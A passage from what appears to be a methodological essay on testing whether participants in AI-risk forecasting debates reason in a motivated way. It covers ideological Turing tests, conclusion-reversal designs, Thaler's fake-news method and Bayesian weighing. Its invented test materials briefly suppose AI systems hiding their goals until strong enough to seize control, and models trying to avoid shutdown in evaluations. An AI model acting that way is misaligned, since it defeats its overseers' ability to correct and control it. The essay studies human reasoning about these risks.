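Live questioning, as Caplan proposed, is harder to prepare for. A judge can ask what would change the writer's estimate and why. Organisers could also ask participants to predict the other group's forecasts, then score those predictions without judges. For example, a concerned participant could predict how far the median skeptic's estimate would move after a "yes" on the METR question about dangerous capabilities (in 2023, from 0.1% to 1%). Someone who expected no movement would have missed something important about the skeptics,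 even if they could recite the skeptics' arguments well.

### Scoring the answers

Suppose judges accept 70% of the genuine statements and 60% of the imitations. The sensitivity index d′ ("d-prime") measures how well they can tell the two apart:

> d′ = z(share of genuine statements accepted) − z(share of imitations accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, 0.25 for 60% and 0.52 for 70%, so d′ is about 0.27. If each judge privately scores every statement for how authentic it sounds, a d′ of 0.27 means that genuine statements score about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on average than imitations. A judge who read one of each and had to pick the genuine one would be right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

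The pass rate of 60% doesn't tell us this, because it also depends on how trusting the judges are:

| Judges | Genuine accepted | Imitations accepted | d′ | Correct when choosing between one of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 70% | 60% | 0.27 | 58% |
| Trusting | 95% | 85% | 0.61 | 67% |
| Suspicious | 45% | 40% | 0.13 | 54% |

The imitators who faced the trusting judges had the highest pass rate but were the easiest to detect. Those who faced the suspicious judges fooled them only 40% of the time, yet the judges could hardly tell their work from genuine work. Comparing the groups' pass rates would be unfair if, say, judges concerned about AI risk were more suspicious of everyone than judges skeptical of it.

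A d′ for one participant is also very imprecise. With ten judgements of genuine statements and ten of imitations, the 95% interval around an estimate of 0.27 runs from roughly −0.9 to 1.4. Excluding zero would take about 200 judgements of each kind, and more if many judges read the same few statements. A small exercise can therefore estimate how well a group understands the other side, but it will rarely show that a particular member has failed.

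### Most people can do a short imitation

Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes an American experiment by Adam Mastroianni, Jason Dana and Kris Nichols. They asked 902 people to write at least 100 words beginning "I'm a Republican because" or "I'm a Democrat because". Half, chosen at random, had to write as a supporter of the party they opposed, and writers earned a bonus if most readers believed them. Another 746 people each read 16 statements and earned money for identifying the fakes.

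The readers did no better than chance at telling real statements from fake ones, with a d′ close to zero for both parties' statements. They were no better at spotting impostors in their own party than in the other. They mostly judged statements real too often, although Democrats were more suspicious of all statements presented as Republican. Fake statements sounded as partisan as real ones, unlike the exaggerated hawk statements of 1972.

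A statistical model could tell real statements from fake ones about 70% of the time, and adding a language model improved the result. But humans missed these differences, and the task may have been too easy for them to matter. One reader commented that anyone can write a paragraph claiming to be a Republican, and that a real Turing test needs questions. The researchers agreed that longer statements or live interaction might expose more impostors. They collected their data in 2019, before participants could ask ChatGPT to write the statement.

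People who identified strongly with a party imitated the other party as well as people with weaker loyalties did. If strong partisans are more prone to motivated reasoning, the experiment didn't help detect them. But the researchers didn't measure motivated reasoning, so this inference depends on how closely it is correlated with party loyalty.

Brand and colleagues measured success differently, by whether people agree with the reasons an opponent attributes to them. They studied British disputes over Brexit, Covid-19 vaccination and veganism. Six hundred people each wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people rated how much they agreed with the reasons, from 1 to 7, without knowing who had written them. Each reason received ratings from ten people on each side.

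An imitation met the absolute criterion if a rater on the imitated side chose "agree" or "strongly agree". It met the relative criterion if its rating was at least as high as the rounded average rating for that side's genuine reasons, to the nearest point.

| View imitated | Mean rating, genuine reasons | Mean rating, imitations | Met absolute criterion | Met relative criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
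| Vegan | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% | 71% |
| Non-vegan | 4.49 | 4.46 | 32% | 71% |
| For vaccines | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% | 54% |
| Against vaccines | 5.57 | 5.00 | 49% | 54% |
| For Brexit | 5.23 | 4.97 | 44% | 66% |
| Against Brexit | 5.12 | 4.88 | 46% | 64% |

On average, imitations were never rated more than 0.75 points below genuine reasons. Vegans seem poor at representing non-vegans by the absolute criterion, but non-vegans gave even their own side's reasons an average rating that rounds to 4, "neither agree nor disagree". A vegan's imitation could therefore meet the relative criterion without anybody agreeing with it, so neither criterion alone is satisfactory in this case.

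People who passed thought slightly better of their opponents. On Brexit, 41% of those who passed disagreed that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed. On veganism, 70% of those who passed disagreed that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed. When Brand and colleagues switched to the relative criterion, those figures became 58% and 56%. Non-vegans met the absolute criterion far more often than vegans did, so much of the 26-point difference could come from vegans judging non-vegans more harshly. The vaccine study did not measure these attitudes.

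The researchers had also expected people who spent more time reading about a dispute or discussing it with opponents to do better. They found no such link, and on veganism these people were less likely to meet the absolute criterion. Organizers of an AI exercise therefore shouldn't assume that a participant who has argued about the subject for years can represent the other side accurately.

People don't always pass short tests. Experimental History mentions a study by Mike Yeomans in which people were bad at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare, the American health insurance law. Mastroianni and colleagues suggest that the topic or the format may explain the difference, although Brand and colleagues also asked for lists of reasons and found high pass rates.

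### Taking the test can change people's views

In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) used the test to reduce hostility between opponents. They analysed data from 203 people, mostly students, who argued for their own position or the opposite one on issues such as abortion law. Everyone had 25 minutes to prepare a case. Some then debated another participant by anonymous chat, while others only wrote. Judges later decided who argued better and who was pretending, and participants earned more if they both argued well and seemed sincere.

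People who wrote the opposite case moved towards it, or at least towards the middle, by 0.91 standard deviations. For those who debated it, the paper gives two figures for the shift, 0.51 and 0.61. Much of the movement remained two to six weeks later. People who wrote in defence of their own side showed no clear change. Both groups that argued the opposite case also felt warmer towards their opponents, but only the debaters still had a detectable improvement at the follow-up.

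The comparison between writing and debating is weak, because the researchers ran all 13 debate sessions before the six writing sessions, and the writing groups had only 52 people. The evidence for the effect of arguing the opposite case is stronger, because the researchers randomly assigned people to a side within each format. Some participants may still have reported changing their views because they guessed the purpose of the exercise.

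If writing the other side's case changes people's risk estimates, running the test in the middle of an exercise will mix its effect with that of the evidence. The organisers should run it after they have measured responses to arguments, and record each participant's risk estimate immediately before and after it.

How much someone's views change after the test is hard to interpret. Gamba and colleagues found no reliable evidence that people the judges rated highly changed their views more. People can also talk themselves into a position by arguing for it, without learning anything, as participants in Little and Nunnari's ballot experiment may have done. A skeptic who raises their estimate after the test isn't necessarily more open to evidence than one who doesn't.

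### What the 2023 participants could summarise

The closest thing to such a test on AI risk is the survey at the end of FRI's 2023 collaboration, in which participants were asked for the three best arguments from each side, including their own. Rosenberg and colleagues grouped the answers by theme and judged that each side's description of the other's case mostly matched what the other side would have said. For instance, both groups gave the difficulty of killing everyone as an argument for low risk and the difficulty of alignment as an argument for high risk.

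The researchers, rather than blind judges, decided whether the lists matched. They knew which group each answer came from and gave no score. Listing three arguments is also easier than writing as an opponent, particularly after two months of practice on the video calls. Blake, a skeptic, came close to writing in the other group's voice, complaining on its behalf about the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness". A judge from the concerned group might have found that convincing or taken it for a parody.

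Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that skeptics were much more likely than concerned participants to name the need for caution about extreme dangers, even unlikely ones, as a strong argument for concern. Claire wrote that because nobody knows what advanced AI could do, people should prepare for the worst. One can accept this argument for precautions and still keep a very low risk estimate. The concerned group mostly argued that catastrophe was *likely*. The skeptics may have replaced an argument that challenged their estimates with one that didn't, or they may have honestly named the argument they found best, as the survey asked.

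The concerned participants' quoted summaries of the skeptics' views also have a gap, which has received less attention. Five skeptics argued that 2100 was too soon for AI to become dangerous enough to cause extinction. None of the quoted summaries makes that point directly, though Vincent came close when he described explosive worldwide growth as unlikely. Yet the groups' median dates for AI displacing humans were four centuries apart. If the quotes are representative, the concerned group omitted one of the main reasons for the skeptics' low estimates. A participant limited to three arguments might have left it out for lack of space, and a blind test with longer statements would help determine whether that was the reason.

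Participants' opinions of each other don't settle whether the two groups understood each other either. Seven of the eleven skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied with the concerned group, and one was dissatisfied. Of the eleven concerned participants, six were satisfied or very satisfied with the skeptics, and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. FRI did not ask participants during the project whether they felt understood, but some commented that the other group had misunderstood their arguments or the facts. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that understanding a case may go deeper than being able to summarise it, and that reaching that deeper understanding may take longer.

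### Failing because the ideas are new

People outside such an exercise may know far less about the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academic researchers, about ideas from AI safety and from ordinary machine learning. The shares who had never heard of an idea, or had only heard of it, were:

| Idea | Unfamiliar |
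|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people find hard to check) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Empirical risk minimisation (a standard principle for training models) | 43% |
| Markov random fields (a type of statistical model) | 41% |

According to the abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, which conflicts with the table, where 37% knew at least a little about it. With either figure, many experts would struggle to write a convincing statement of the case for concern about AI risk, which often relies on the idea.

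In Field's survey, the least concerned experts knew least about safety concepts, while the most concerned were slightly less familiar with machine learning. A skeptical engineer and a safety researcher might therefore each fail to imitate the other for lack of reading. We can't tell from the survey whether unfamiliarity makes people less worried or whether people who aren't worried don't bother to read. Only about 10% of the experts Field contacted replied, so the survey's percentages may not hold for AI experts as a whole.

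Organisers can reduce the problem by asking participants how familiar they are with both cases, then giving everyone the same short briefing before the test. If a participant fails without the briefing and passes after it, ignorance was probably the reason for the failure. But a directional motive can also cause ignorance, by leading someone to avoid the material. The investigator could offer participants further reading on both sides and see which side they choose.

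### What a pass or a failure says about motives

A skilled motivated reasoner can pass the test. Someone who wants to reject a case may study it closely to rebut it, as the students in Edwards and Smith's experiment did when they spent longer on unwelcome arguments. A safety researcher who has answered every well-known skeptic could probably write an excellent skeptical essay and still give reassuring evidence too little weight. A skeptic who has spent years rebutting the case for danger could probably argue that case just as well and still give alarming evidence too little weight. A principled person who has read little can fail, and so can one who understands a view but writes badly or can't sound sincere about it.

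If 80% of principled participants and 70% of motivated ones passed the test, a pass would lower an investigator's estimate of the chance that a participant is motivated from 50% to only 47%, and a failure would raise it to 60%. Nobody has measured these rates for AI risk, but the high pass rates in Britain and America suggest that a short written test will be poor at telling the two groups apart.

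Judges should write down why they rejected each statement, because the kind of mistake may be more informative than the failure itself. A participant who knows little about a view will probably omit things and be vague. Someone with a directional motive should tend to make mistakes that weaken the opposing case, such as having concerned people claim certainty or skeptics claim that AI is harmless. Dropping qualifications could still be an ordinary failure of memory, as Dawes and his colleagues recognised. To check, an investigator can ask the same participant to imitate a view in a dispute they don't care about. If they exaggerate there too, a motive is a poor explanation.

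Passing the test rules out some innocent explanations for a participant's failure to update. At the level of detail the test reached, they can't claim that they had never encountered the arguments or had rejected only a caricature of them. If they also respond weakly to those arguments, the remaining explanations include a different prior, a different picture of how AI works, a standard of evidence they apply generally, and a directional motive.

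## Reversing the conclusion to test a participant's standards

When a participant understands the other side's case but isn't persuaded, an investigator can use a conclusion-reversal test to check whether they would judge a similar case the same way if it supported the opposite conclusion. The investigator shows people the same argument or evidence with opposite conclusions and compares how they judge it.

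### Keeping the evidence fixed

Kahan thinks the best test of politically motivated reasoning changes what a piece of evidence means to people while keeping the evidence the same. In one study he lists, everyone watched the same film of a political protest and judged whether the protesters had used violence against onlookers, but the experimenters varied the film's political meaning. If people see violence when they dislike the cause and a peaceful protest when they like it, the difference can't come from the film. In other studies he lists, people judged whether particular scientists were experts on subjects such as climate change and nuclear power, or what a small table of figures showed about gun control.

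Kahan calls it invalid to compare how far each side moves after seeing a different piece of unwelcome evidence, because one piece may be weaker. Using the same evidence in both versions removes the need to measure its strength.

### What 51 experiments found

Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, combined the results of 51 American experiments that used versions of this design, with 18,815 participants. Some experiments changed the result of a study, as Lord, Ross and Lepper did with capital punishment. Others changed who supported something, for example by presenting the same welfare policy as the work of Democrats or Republicans. Ditto and colleagues left out experiments that only asked for people's general opinions afterwards, because honest differences in prior beliefs could easily explain differences in those opinions. They also left out experiments with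 loosely matched materials, including Taber and Lodge's, which used arguments on gun control and affirmative action.

They expressed the bias in each experiment as a correlation, r, which is zero if people judge the welcome and unwelcome versions alike:

| | Average r | 95% interval for the average |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.245 | 0.208 to 0.280 |
| Liberals | 0.235 | 0.192 to 0.276 |
| Conservatives | 0.255 | 0.205 to 0.304 |

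If half the participants see each version, a correlation of 0.245 means that their average ratings differ by about half a standard deviation. Someone who saw the welcome version would give a higher rating than someone who saw the unwelcome version about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. This tendency is real, but we can learn very little about a person from one rating.

The two political groups were about equally biased. But when 951 visitors to a website rated how biased the average Democrat and the average Republican were, supporters of each party rated the other side as more biased. Concerned and skeptical participants in the AI debate may be no better at judging each other's bias.

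The size of the bias varied widely between experiments. Ditto and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new experiment could be anywhere from 0.003 to 0.486, so the average is a poor guide to what an exercise on AI risk would find. The 42 published experiments averaged 0.266 and the nine unpublished ones 0.139, which might mean that weak results are less likely to be published, though a separate statistical check found no sign of that. The two largest effects, 0.70 and 0.64, came from two of the five smallest experiments.

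One gun control experiment in their table shows that an overall bias near zero can hide a preference shared by both groups. The overall bias was 0.01, but liberals scored 0.27 and conservatives −0.25, meaning that both groups thought better of the research when its result suited liberals. The material may have been badly matched, or both groups may have found that result more believable. Partisan bias would have made the groups prefer opposite versions, and an investigator should look for opposite preferences in an AI exercise too.

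### Wishes and expectations

*Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) argues that reversing a study's result or changing who endorses a policy alters not only whether people welcome the conclusion but also other things that affect their reasoning. The most obvious is how well the conclusion fits what they already believe, since people can reasonably be more suspicious of a surprising result. Changing the party that endorses a policy has a similar problem, because people may sincerely trust their party's judgement.

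Celniker and Ditto (2024), in *Of preferences and priors*, tried to answer this objection with four experiments on 4,010 people. Celniker (2022), in *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*, gives a fuller account of what appear to be the same experiments. In the first experiment, participants rated how strongly they supported capital punishment and, separately, how well they thought it deterred violent crime. They then read about a study that compared murder rates in ten pairs of neighbouring states, where only one state in each pair had the death penalty.

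Half the participants rated the study's methods before they learned its result, and the other half rated them afterwards. They answered specific questions, such as whether ten pairs of states was an appropriate sample. Both groups read that murder rates were lower in the death-penalty state in eight of the ten pairs.

People who didn't know the result gave the methods much the same ratings whatever they thought of capital punishment. Among those who knew it, each extra point of support on a seven-point scale went with a rating 0.26 points higher. Nearly all of this difference came from opponents, who rated the methods almost a point lower if they had already seen the unwelcome result. Supporters who knew the result rated them only slightly higher than supporters who didn't.

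Unlike ordinary reversal, these ratings show what each side thinks of the method before anyone knows whom the result will help. If skeptics of AI risk simply dislike surveys of experts, they will rate a survey's methods poorly both before and after they see its findings.

It is harder to say whether the bias came from people's preferences or their prior beliefs. In the capital punishment experiment, beliefs about deterrence still affected people's ratings after Celniker controlled for their support for capital punishment, while support had no clear effect. In the second experiment, on whether warnings about distressing material reduce anxiety, support for the warnings had an effect and beliefs did not. Celniker and Ditto conclude that, across all four experiments, preferences and prior beliefs each biased people's judgements independently.

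The effect of preferences is the better evidence of a directional motive, but the measures of preference and belief were strongly correlated (0.72 in the first experiment). A single question is also an imprecise measure of belief. If the question misses part of a person's belief about deterrence, their support for the policy may reflect that part, and an effect of belief will then look like an effect of preference.

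Celniker argues that even prior beliefs shouldn't affect how someone rates a study's methods. Critics had replied that a person who is certain of the truth can reasonably think less of a study that contradicts it. In Celniker's view, this defence fails if the person has any doubt. That seems too strong, because even for someone who is only fairly confident, an unexpected result makes a hidden fault, such as an error in the data, more likely. But the result doesn't change features that everybody can see, such as a sample size of ten pairs of states, so questions about those features are the most useful for an investigator to ask.

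Opponents of capital punishment found the study more credible if they had rated its methods before seeing the result. But in most of the experiments, people who rated the methods first changed their beliefs no more than people who had known the result from the start.

### A message that carries no information about its source

Michael Thaler's experiment in *The Fake News Effect* avoids the problem of prior beliefs in a different way, by building the evidence around whatever each person already believes. About 1,000 Americans took part online. For each question, the procedure had four steps:

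1. The participant gives a number that they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. This is the median of their beliefs.
2. A computer picks one of two sources at random. One always tells the truth and the other always lies.
3. The source sends a message that the right answer is higher, or lower, than the participant's number.
4. The participant, who doesn't know which source sent the message, estimates the chance that it came from the truthful one.

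Because the message refers to the participant's own median, both sources are equally likely to send it. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so it shouldn't change the participant's trust in the source.

In Thaler's model, people with a motive behave as if they had received an additional signal that favours the answer they like. In odds form:

> odds that the source is truthful = starting odds × likelihood ratio × motive

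With a likelihood ratio of 1, only a motive that acts when the message arrives can move the odds.

Nine of the ten main topics were political, including crime under President Obama, racial discrimination in hiring, climate change and gun laws. The tenth was participants' own performance in the experiment compared with others'. On the political topics, people thought messages that suited their party were 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't, with a standard error of 0.6 points. If their answers were centred on 50%, they would have given welcome messages a 54.5% chance of being true and unwelcome ones 45.5%, as if a welcome message had a likelihood ratio of 1.2 in favour of its source.

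The difference was clear on eight of the nine political topics, and it was larger among stronger partisans. People trusted messages on three neutral topics less than welcome political messages but more than unwelcome ones. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and got the same main result.

On topics where people were likely to have a motive, the bias led them to trust false messages that reinforced their mistakes more than true messages that corrected them. It also made them more likely to move away from the average person's answer than towards it, although the messages gave them no good reason to do either.

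The method depends on participants reporting their medians correctly. If a participant gives 30 as their median but thinks there is a 60% chance that the answer is higher, they should give a "higher" message a 60% chance of being true and a "lower" message a 40% chance. This 20-point gap would arise without any motivated reasoning, and it is more than twice the size of Thaler's effect. Thaler found that misreported medians were unlikely to explain his results. He also notes that a participant who thought the lying source sent random messages should still learn nothing, because a random message would also be "higher" half the time.

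### A six-step argument in both directions

An exercise on AI risk could use all three methods. What follows is a proposal, and the materials in it are invented. The first pair tests the skeptics' complaint about long theoretical arguments:

| Step | Argument for catastrophe | Argument for safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Companies will build AI systems that can carry out plans lasting months | Companies will build AI systems that can carry out plans lasting months |
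| 2 | The most capable systems will win customers and take over most important work | The most reliable systems will win customers and take over most important work |
| 3 | People will be unable to check most of what these systems do | People will use some of these systems to check what the others do |
| 4 | Training will leave some systems with goals that their developers didn't intend | Training will leave nearly all systems with the goals that their developers intended |
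| 5 | Those systems will hide their goals until they are strong enough to act | The few exceptions will reveal their goals before they are strong enough to act |
| 6 | People will fail to stop them, and humanity will permanently lose control | People will stop them, and humanity will permanently keep control |

Each participant would read one version, list their objections and rate how well the argument supports its conclusion. A few weeks later they would read the other version and do the same.

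Only some objections should carry over to the reversed argument. A skeptic might reject the argument for catastrophe because they think step 5 is false, since a system clever enough to hide its goals would be hard to produce by accident. That objection concerns one claim and doesn't commit them to any view of the argument for safety. But if they object that six uncertain steps give a conclusion little support, or that none of the steps rests on data, the same objection applies to the argument for safety.

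A skeptic who applies this standard consistently can still be confident that AI will be safe, perhaps because of how earlier technologies turned out, but they should say that the six-step argument isn't the reason. A skeptic who finds the six-step argument fairly convincing has held arguments for catastrophe to a stricter standard than arguments for safety.

The same test applies to participants who are concerned about AI risk. A participant who accepts the argument for catastrophe because every step sounds plausible should give some credit to an argument for safety whose steps sound equally plausible. If they dismiss the safety argument as "a string of hopeful assumptions", the investigator can ask why a similar objection doesn't apply to the argument for catastrophe.

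### A historical record with a number missing

The concerned group's doubts about base rates allow a cleaner reversal, in which a single number changes:

> Suppose researchers search scientific journals and newspapers from 1850 to 1970 for technologies that at least three specialists publicly warned could cause a disaster. They find 40. Two historians, working separately, judge whether a disaster of the kind predicted followed within 50 years. They agree that it did in [3 / 25] of the 40 cases.

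Participants would rate how relevant this record is to AI and how well the researchers chose their cases. Neither answer should depend on how many warnings came true. A concerned participant who reads that 3 warnings out of 40 came true may say that AI is too different from earlier technologies for the record to matter, but that objection would apply equally if 25 had come true. A skeptic who thinks 3 out of 40 is a sensible starting point for estimating the risk from AI should also accept 25 out of 40 as one, and should be much more worried by it.

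Both versions begin with "suppose", so nobody has to believe a false report. The investigator could also use Celniker's method and ask half of each group to rate the record before seeing the number. Their answers would show whether concerned participants object to such records in general or only to reassuring ones.

Interpreting the results requires comparing both groups. Suppose skeptics rate the record's relevance at 5 out of 7 when three warnings came true and 3 out of 7 when 25 came true, while concerned participants rate it 2 and 5 in the same two cases. Each group finds history more relevant when it supports their own side. If both groups rated it 5 and 3, as with the research on gun control, the wording would be a more likely explanation than bias.

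If each person saw only one version, detecting a difference of half a standard deviation with 80% power would take about 64 people per version, or 128 in each group. FRI's 2023 exercise had 11 per group. A small exercise would have to show everyone both versions, and would need several pairs of versions before we could infer much about any one person.

### Thaler's test with questions about AI

Thaler's method requires a question whose right answer the organisers know, so they can't use it on the probability of a catastrophe by 2100. They can use it on a result that participants haven't seen, such as a new model's score on a private benchmark. They could also obtain an unpublished safety evaluation and ask participants in what percentage of test runs the model tried to avoid being shut down.

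A skeptic might put the median at 4% and a concerned participant at 20%. Each then reads a message saying that the true figure is higher or lower than their own median, and judges whether the source is truthful. Their 16-point difference doesn't matter because each message refers to the participant's own median.

Reversing the conclusion could help to separate confirmation bias from a wish to have been right, which responses to arguments alone can't do for concerned participants. If they trust a "higher" conclusion more, a wish to have been right is the more likely explanation, whereas if they trust "lower" more, they are probably hoping for good news. For skeptics, both hope and a wish to have been right favour "lower", so the test could show that they have a motive but not which one.

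The organisers need to choose questions where it's clear which answer each side would prefer. An engineer who doubts the risk may be delighted by a high score on a coding benchmark, while a safety researcher may be alarmed by it or feel vindicated. The organisers could ask a few people from each camp, outside the exercise, which answer their side would prefer. They should also avoid questions whose answer a participant might guess exactly. If the model never resisted shutdown and a participant's median is 0%, neither "higher" nor "lower" is true.

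Participants may also misstate their medians. A skeptic who expects 6% but writes 4% to look unworried has an honest reason to find "higher" more believable, and this could cancel out a motive to believe "lower". The organisers can check for this by offering a small bet that the answer is above or below the stated number. Someone who strongly prefers one side of the bet hasn't given their median.

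The method works much better for groups than for individuals. If answers varied as much as they did in Thaler's experiment, 11 people answering 20 questions each would give a standard error of roughly 4 points, so a difference of 9 points would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. For one person answering 20 questions, the standard error would be about 13 points.

### Poor matches, suspicious experts and fair exceptions

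The two six-step arguments aren't equally good, even though they look alike. There may be more evidence about whether training gives systems unintended goals than about whether people can use AI systems to check one another. Ditto and colleagues would probably have excluded this pair from their analysis for the same reason they excluded Taber and Lodge's essays. People with no public position on AI risk could rate each step, and the organisers could rewrite any matching steps whose ratings differed sharply. The historical record has less of this problem because its wording stays the same.

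Experts will also realise they are being tested. Someone who reads an argument for catastrophe in week two and its mirror image in week five may remember the first answer and repeat it to look consistent. Spacing the versions out and mixing them with other tasks should help, and the organisers can ask at the end what participants thought the study was about. Recognising the test matters less when people judge a real study's methods before anyone has seen its results, because there is no earlier answer to match. They may still guess what a well-known research group found.

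A standard can have a legitimate exception too. The concerned participants who compared AI with the arrival of humans, which was often disastrous for other species, might reject the record of past technologies without contradicting themselves. They could say that a base rate is relevant only when the past cases share the feature that makes AI dangerous, and that steam engines and vaccines weren't more intelligent than the people who made them. A skeptic might accept a long argument for safety because several of its steps describe what companies already do, and reject a long argument for catastrophe because its later steps have never happened.

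Participants can defend almost any double standard by making up an exception afterwards, so the investigator should ask them to state the exception as a general rule and then test that rule on a new case. If the skeptic's rule is that long arguments are acceptable when most steps have precedents, the next item could be a long argument for danger that meets this condition. If the concerned participant's rule is that past cases count only if they involve something more intelligent than its rivals, the next item could be a reassuring case that fits, such as a species that has flourished alongside humans. A participant who accepts the new item has a more complicated standard than the first test suggested, but one who finds another exception each time the conclusion is unwelcome is much harder to defend.

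## Combining the measures into a judgement

A participant may change standards whenever an investigator reverses a conclusion, yet still write an excellent summary of the opposing case. The investigator can weigh mixed results like these using Bayes' rule. For each result, the investigator estimates how probable it would be if the participant were engaged in motivated reasoning, and how probable it would be if their resistance were principled. The first estimate divided by the second is the likelihood ratio.

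### A worked example

Suppose the investigator initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a participant's reasoning is motivated. The figures in this example are invented, and the participant could belong to either group.

| Result | Probability if motivated | Probability if principled | Likelihood ratio | Chance of motivated reasoning afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated more on welcome arguments | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 46% |
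| Gave opposing arguments low ratings | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 55% |
| Passed the ideological Turing test | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.71 | 46% |
| Fell short of the promised update | 0.6 | 0.25 | 2.4 | 67% |
| Changed standards on reversal | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 91% |

The three usual diagnostics raise the investigator's estimate only from 30% to 46%, because the pass exactly cancels the low ratings. The reversal test contributes most because principled participants rarely fail it, although it would miss half of motivated participants. Low ratings would catch 70% of motivated participants, but also half of principled ones.

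The answer depends heavily on some of the assumptions and hardly at all on others. Each row below changes one thing in the example:

| Change | Final chance of motivated reasoning |
|---|---|
| Start at 10% | 73% |
| Start at 50% | 96% |
| 70% of motivated and 80% of principled participants pass the ideological Turing test | 93% |
| 30% of principled participants change standards on reversal | 77% |
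| The participant keeps the same standard on reversal | 53% |

The 10% failure rate for principled participants on the reversal test deserves the most scrutiny. Experts often have a good reason to treat two similar-looking arguments differently, and an investigator who doesn't understand the reason may mistake this for a change of standard. A participant who did well on all five measures would end with a 3% probability of motivated reasoning, so the method can be used to clear people as well as accuse them.

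The calculation also assumes that motivated reasoning and principled resistance are the only possibilities. Suppose the investigator instead starts with 30% for motivated reasoning, 50% for principled resistance and 20% for confirmation bias. Someone with confirmation bias might produce the five results, in the order of the table, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. The chance of motivated reasoning would then be 72%, with 23% for confirmation bias and only 5% for principled resistance. The investigator could be fairly sure that the participant had mishandled evidence, but much less sure that a wish was the cause.

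Better figures would have to come from people whose motives the investigator knows something about. The investigator could assign people at random to argue a side, as Little and Nunnari did with ballot proposals, and then give all five tests to them and to an unassigned comparison group. The resulting figures still might not apply to someone who has spent ten years on one side of the AI debate. Until such figures exist, one person from each camp could write down their own probabilities before seeing any results, and the investigator could report the answer under both sets.

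### Results that share a cause

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the results are independent once we know which explanation is true, and they almost certainly aren't. Anyone who finds an argument weak will tend to give it a low rating and change their view little after reading it, whether or not they have a motive. Once we know that their view changed little, the low rating adds almost no evidence.

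The investigator therefore needs to ask a narrower question about each new result. Among principled participants who updated asymmetrically, how many would also give opposing arguments low ratings? If the answer is 85%, compared with 90% of motivated participants who updated asymmetrically, the ratio for low ratings falls from 1.4 to 1.06. The same kind of invented adjustment for the later measures gives:

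| Result | Ratio on its own | Ratio given the results above it |
|---|---|---|
| Updated more on welcome arguments | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Gave opposing arguments low ratings | 1.4 | 0.90/0.85 = 1.06 |
| Passed the ideological Turing test | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Fell short of the promised update | 2.4 | 0.70/0.50 = 1.4 |
| Changed standards on reversal | 5.0 | 0.60/0.25 = 2.4 |
| All five together | 24 | 5.1 |
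| Final chance, starting from 30% | 91% | 69% |

An investigator who can't estimate these conditional probabilities could take the square root of the combined ratio as a rough precaution. The square root of 24 is 4.9, which gives a probability of 68%. Correlation can also strengthen the evidence. If principled people hardly ever showed two of the results together and motivated people often did, the pair would be stronger evidence than the separate ratios suggest. But the measures here share obvious innocent causes, such as a low prior or a distrust of theory, so an investigator should expect their combined evidence to be weaker than those ratios suggest.

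### What eleven people can show

The Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people in each group in 2023. Suppose an investigator gives each person one score for asymmetric updating and compares the groups' averages at the conventional 5% significance level. The difference between the averages has a standard error of √(2/11), or 0.43 standard deviations. The true difference would have to be about 2.9 standard errors, or 1.25 standard deviations, for the investigator to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

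Few psychological differences are that large. Ditto and colleagues combined experiments on partisan bias and found a bias of about half a standard deviation. An exercise with 11 people per group would detect a group difference of that size only about one time in five. Bowes and colleagues found that liberals and conservatives differed in updating by about 0.05 standard deviations. Detecting that difference with a single score per person would take about 6,300 people in each group.

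A significant result from such a small exercise would also give a misleading estimate of the difference's size. The observed difference has to reach 0.89 standard deviations to count as significant, so if the true difference were 0.5, every significant result in the right direction would exaggerate it by at least three quarters. If the result isn't significant, the organisers can't conclude that the two groups are equally biased. Testing whether one group is biased at all, by comparing its average with zero, is somewhat easier, but with 11 people it still requires a true bias of about 0.94 standard deviations.

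Repeated measures help, because averaging a person's responses to many pairs of arguments removes some of the noise. If only about a quarter of the variation came from stable differences between people, as Bowes and colleagues found for political beliefs, more pairs would have this effect in an AI exercise with 11 people per group:

| Argument pairs per person | Share of variation in scores due to stable differences between people | Smallest difference between groups found with 80% power |
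|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1.25 |
| 4 | 57% | 0.83 |
| 12 | 80% | 0.70 |
| 40 | 93% | 0.65 |

The unit in the last column is still the standard deviation of a single response. The value there can't fall below 0.63 however many pairs each person reads, because the 11 people differ from one another. Increasing each group to 44 people, with 12 pairs each, would bring it down to 0.34.

Organisers therefore need more participants to support claims about groups, and more measurements of each participant to support claims about individuals. On these assumptions, twelve pairs would give a reasonably reliable score for one participant. If stable differences between participants account for only a tenth of the variation, which is plausible for a gap between two responses, the same reliability would take 36 pairs. Participants are unlikely to read 72 carefully matched essays about AI risk, so organisers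 would probably need shorter items, such as single findings.

A finding about a group is also weak evidence about its individual members. Even if one group were on average 1.25 standard deviations more biased than the other, a randomly chosen member of the more biased group would be less biased than a randomly chosen member of the other nearly one time in five.

### Each side expects the other to fail

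Participants will have views about the outcome before anyone takes a test. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross asked 24 Stanford students how strongly they and the average American showed eight biases, including the tendency to judge new information by whether it fits existing beliefs. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students gave themselves a mean of 5.31 and the average American 6.75. They may have been right about the average American, but 30 students in the next year's class rated themselves at 5.05 and their average classmate at 5.85, and a class can't be less biased than its own average member.

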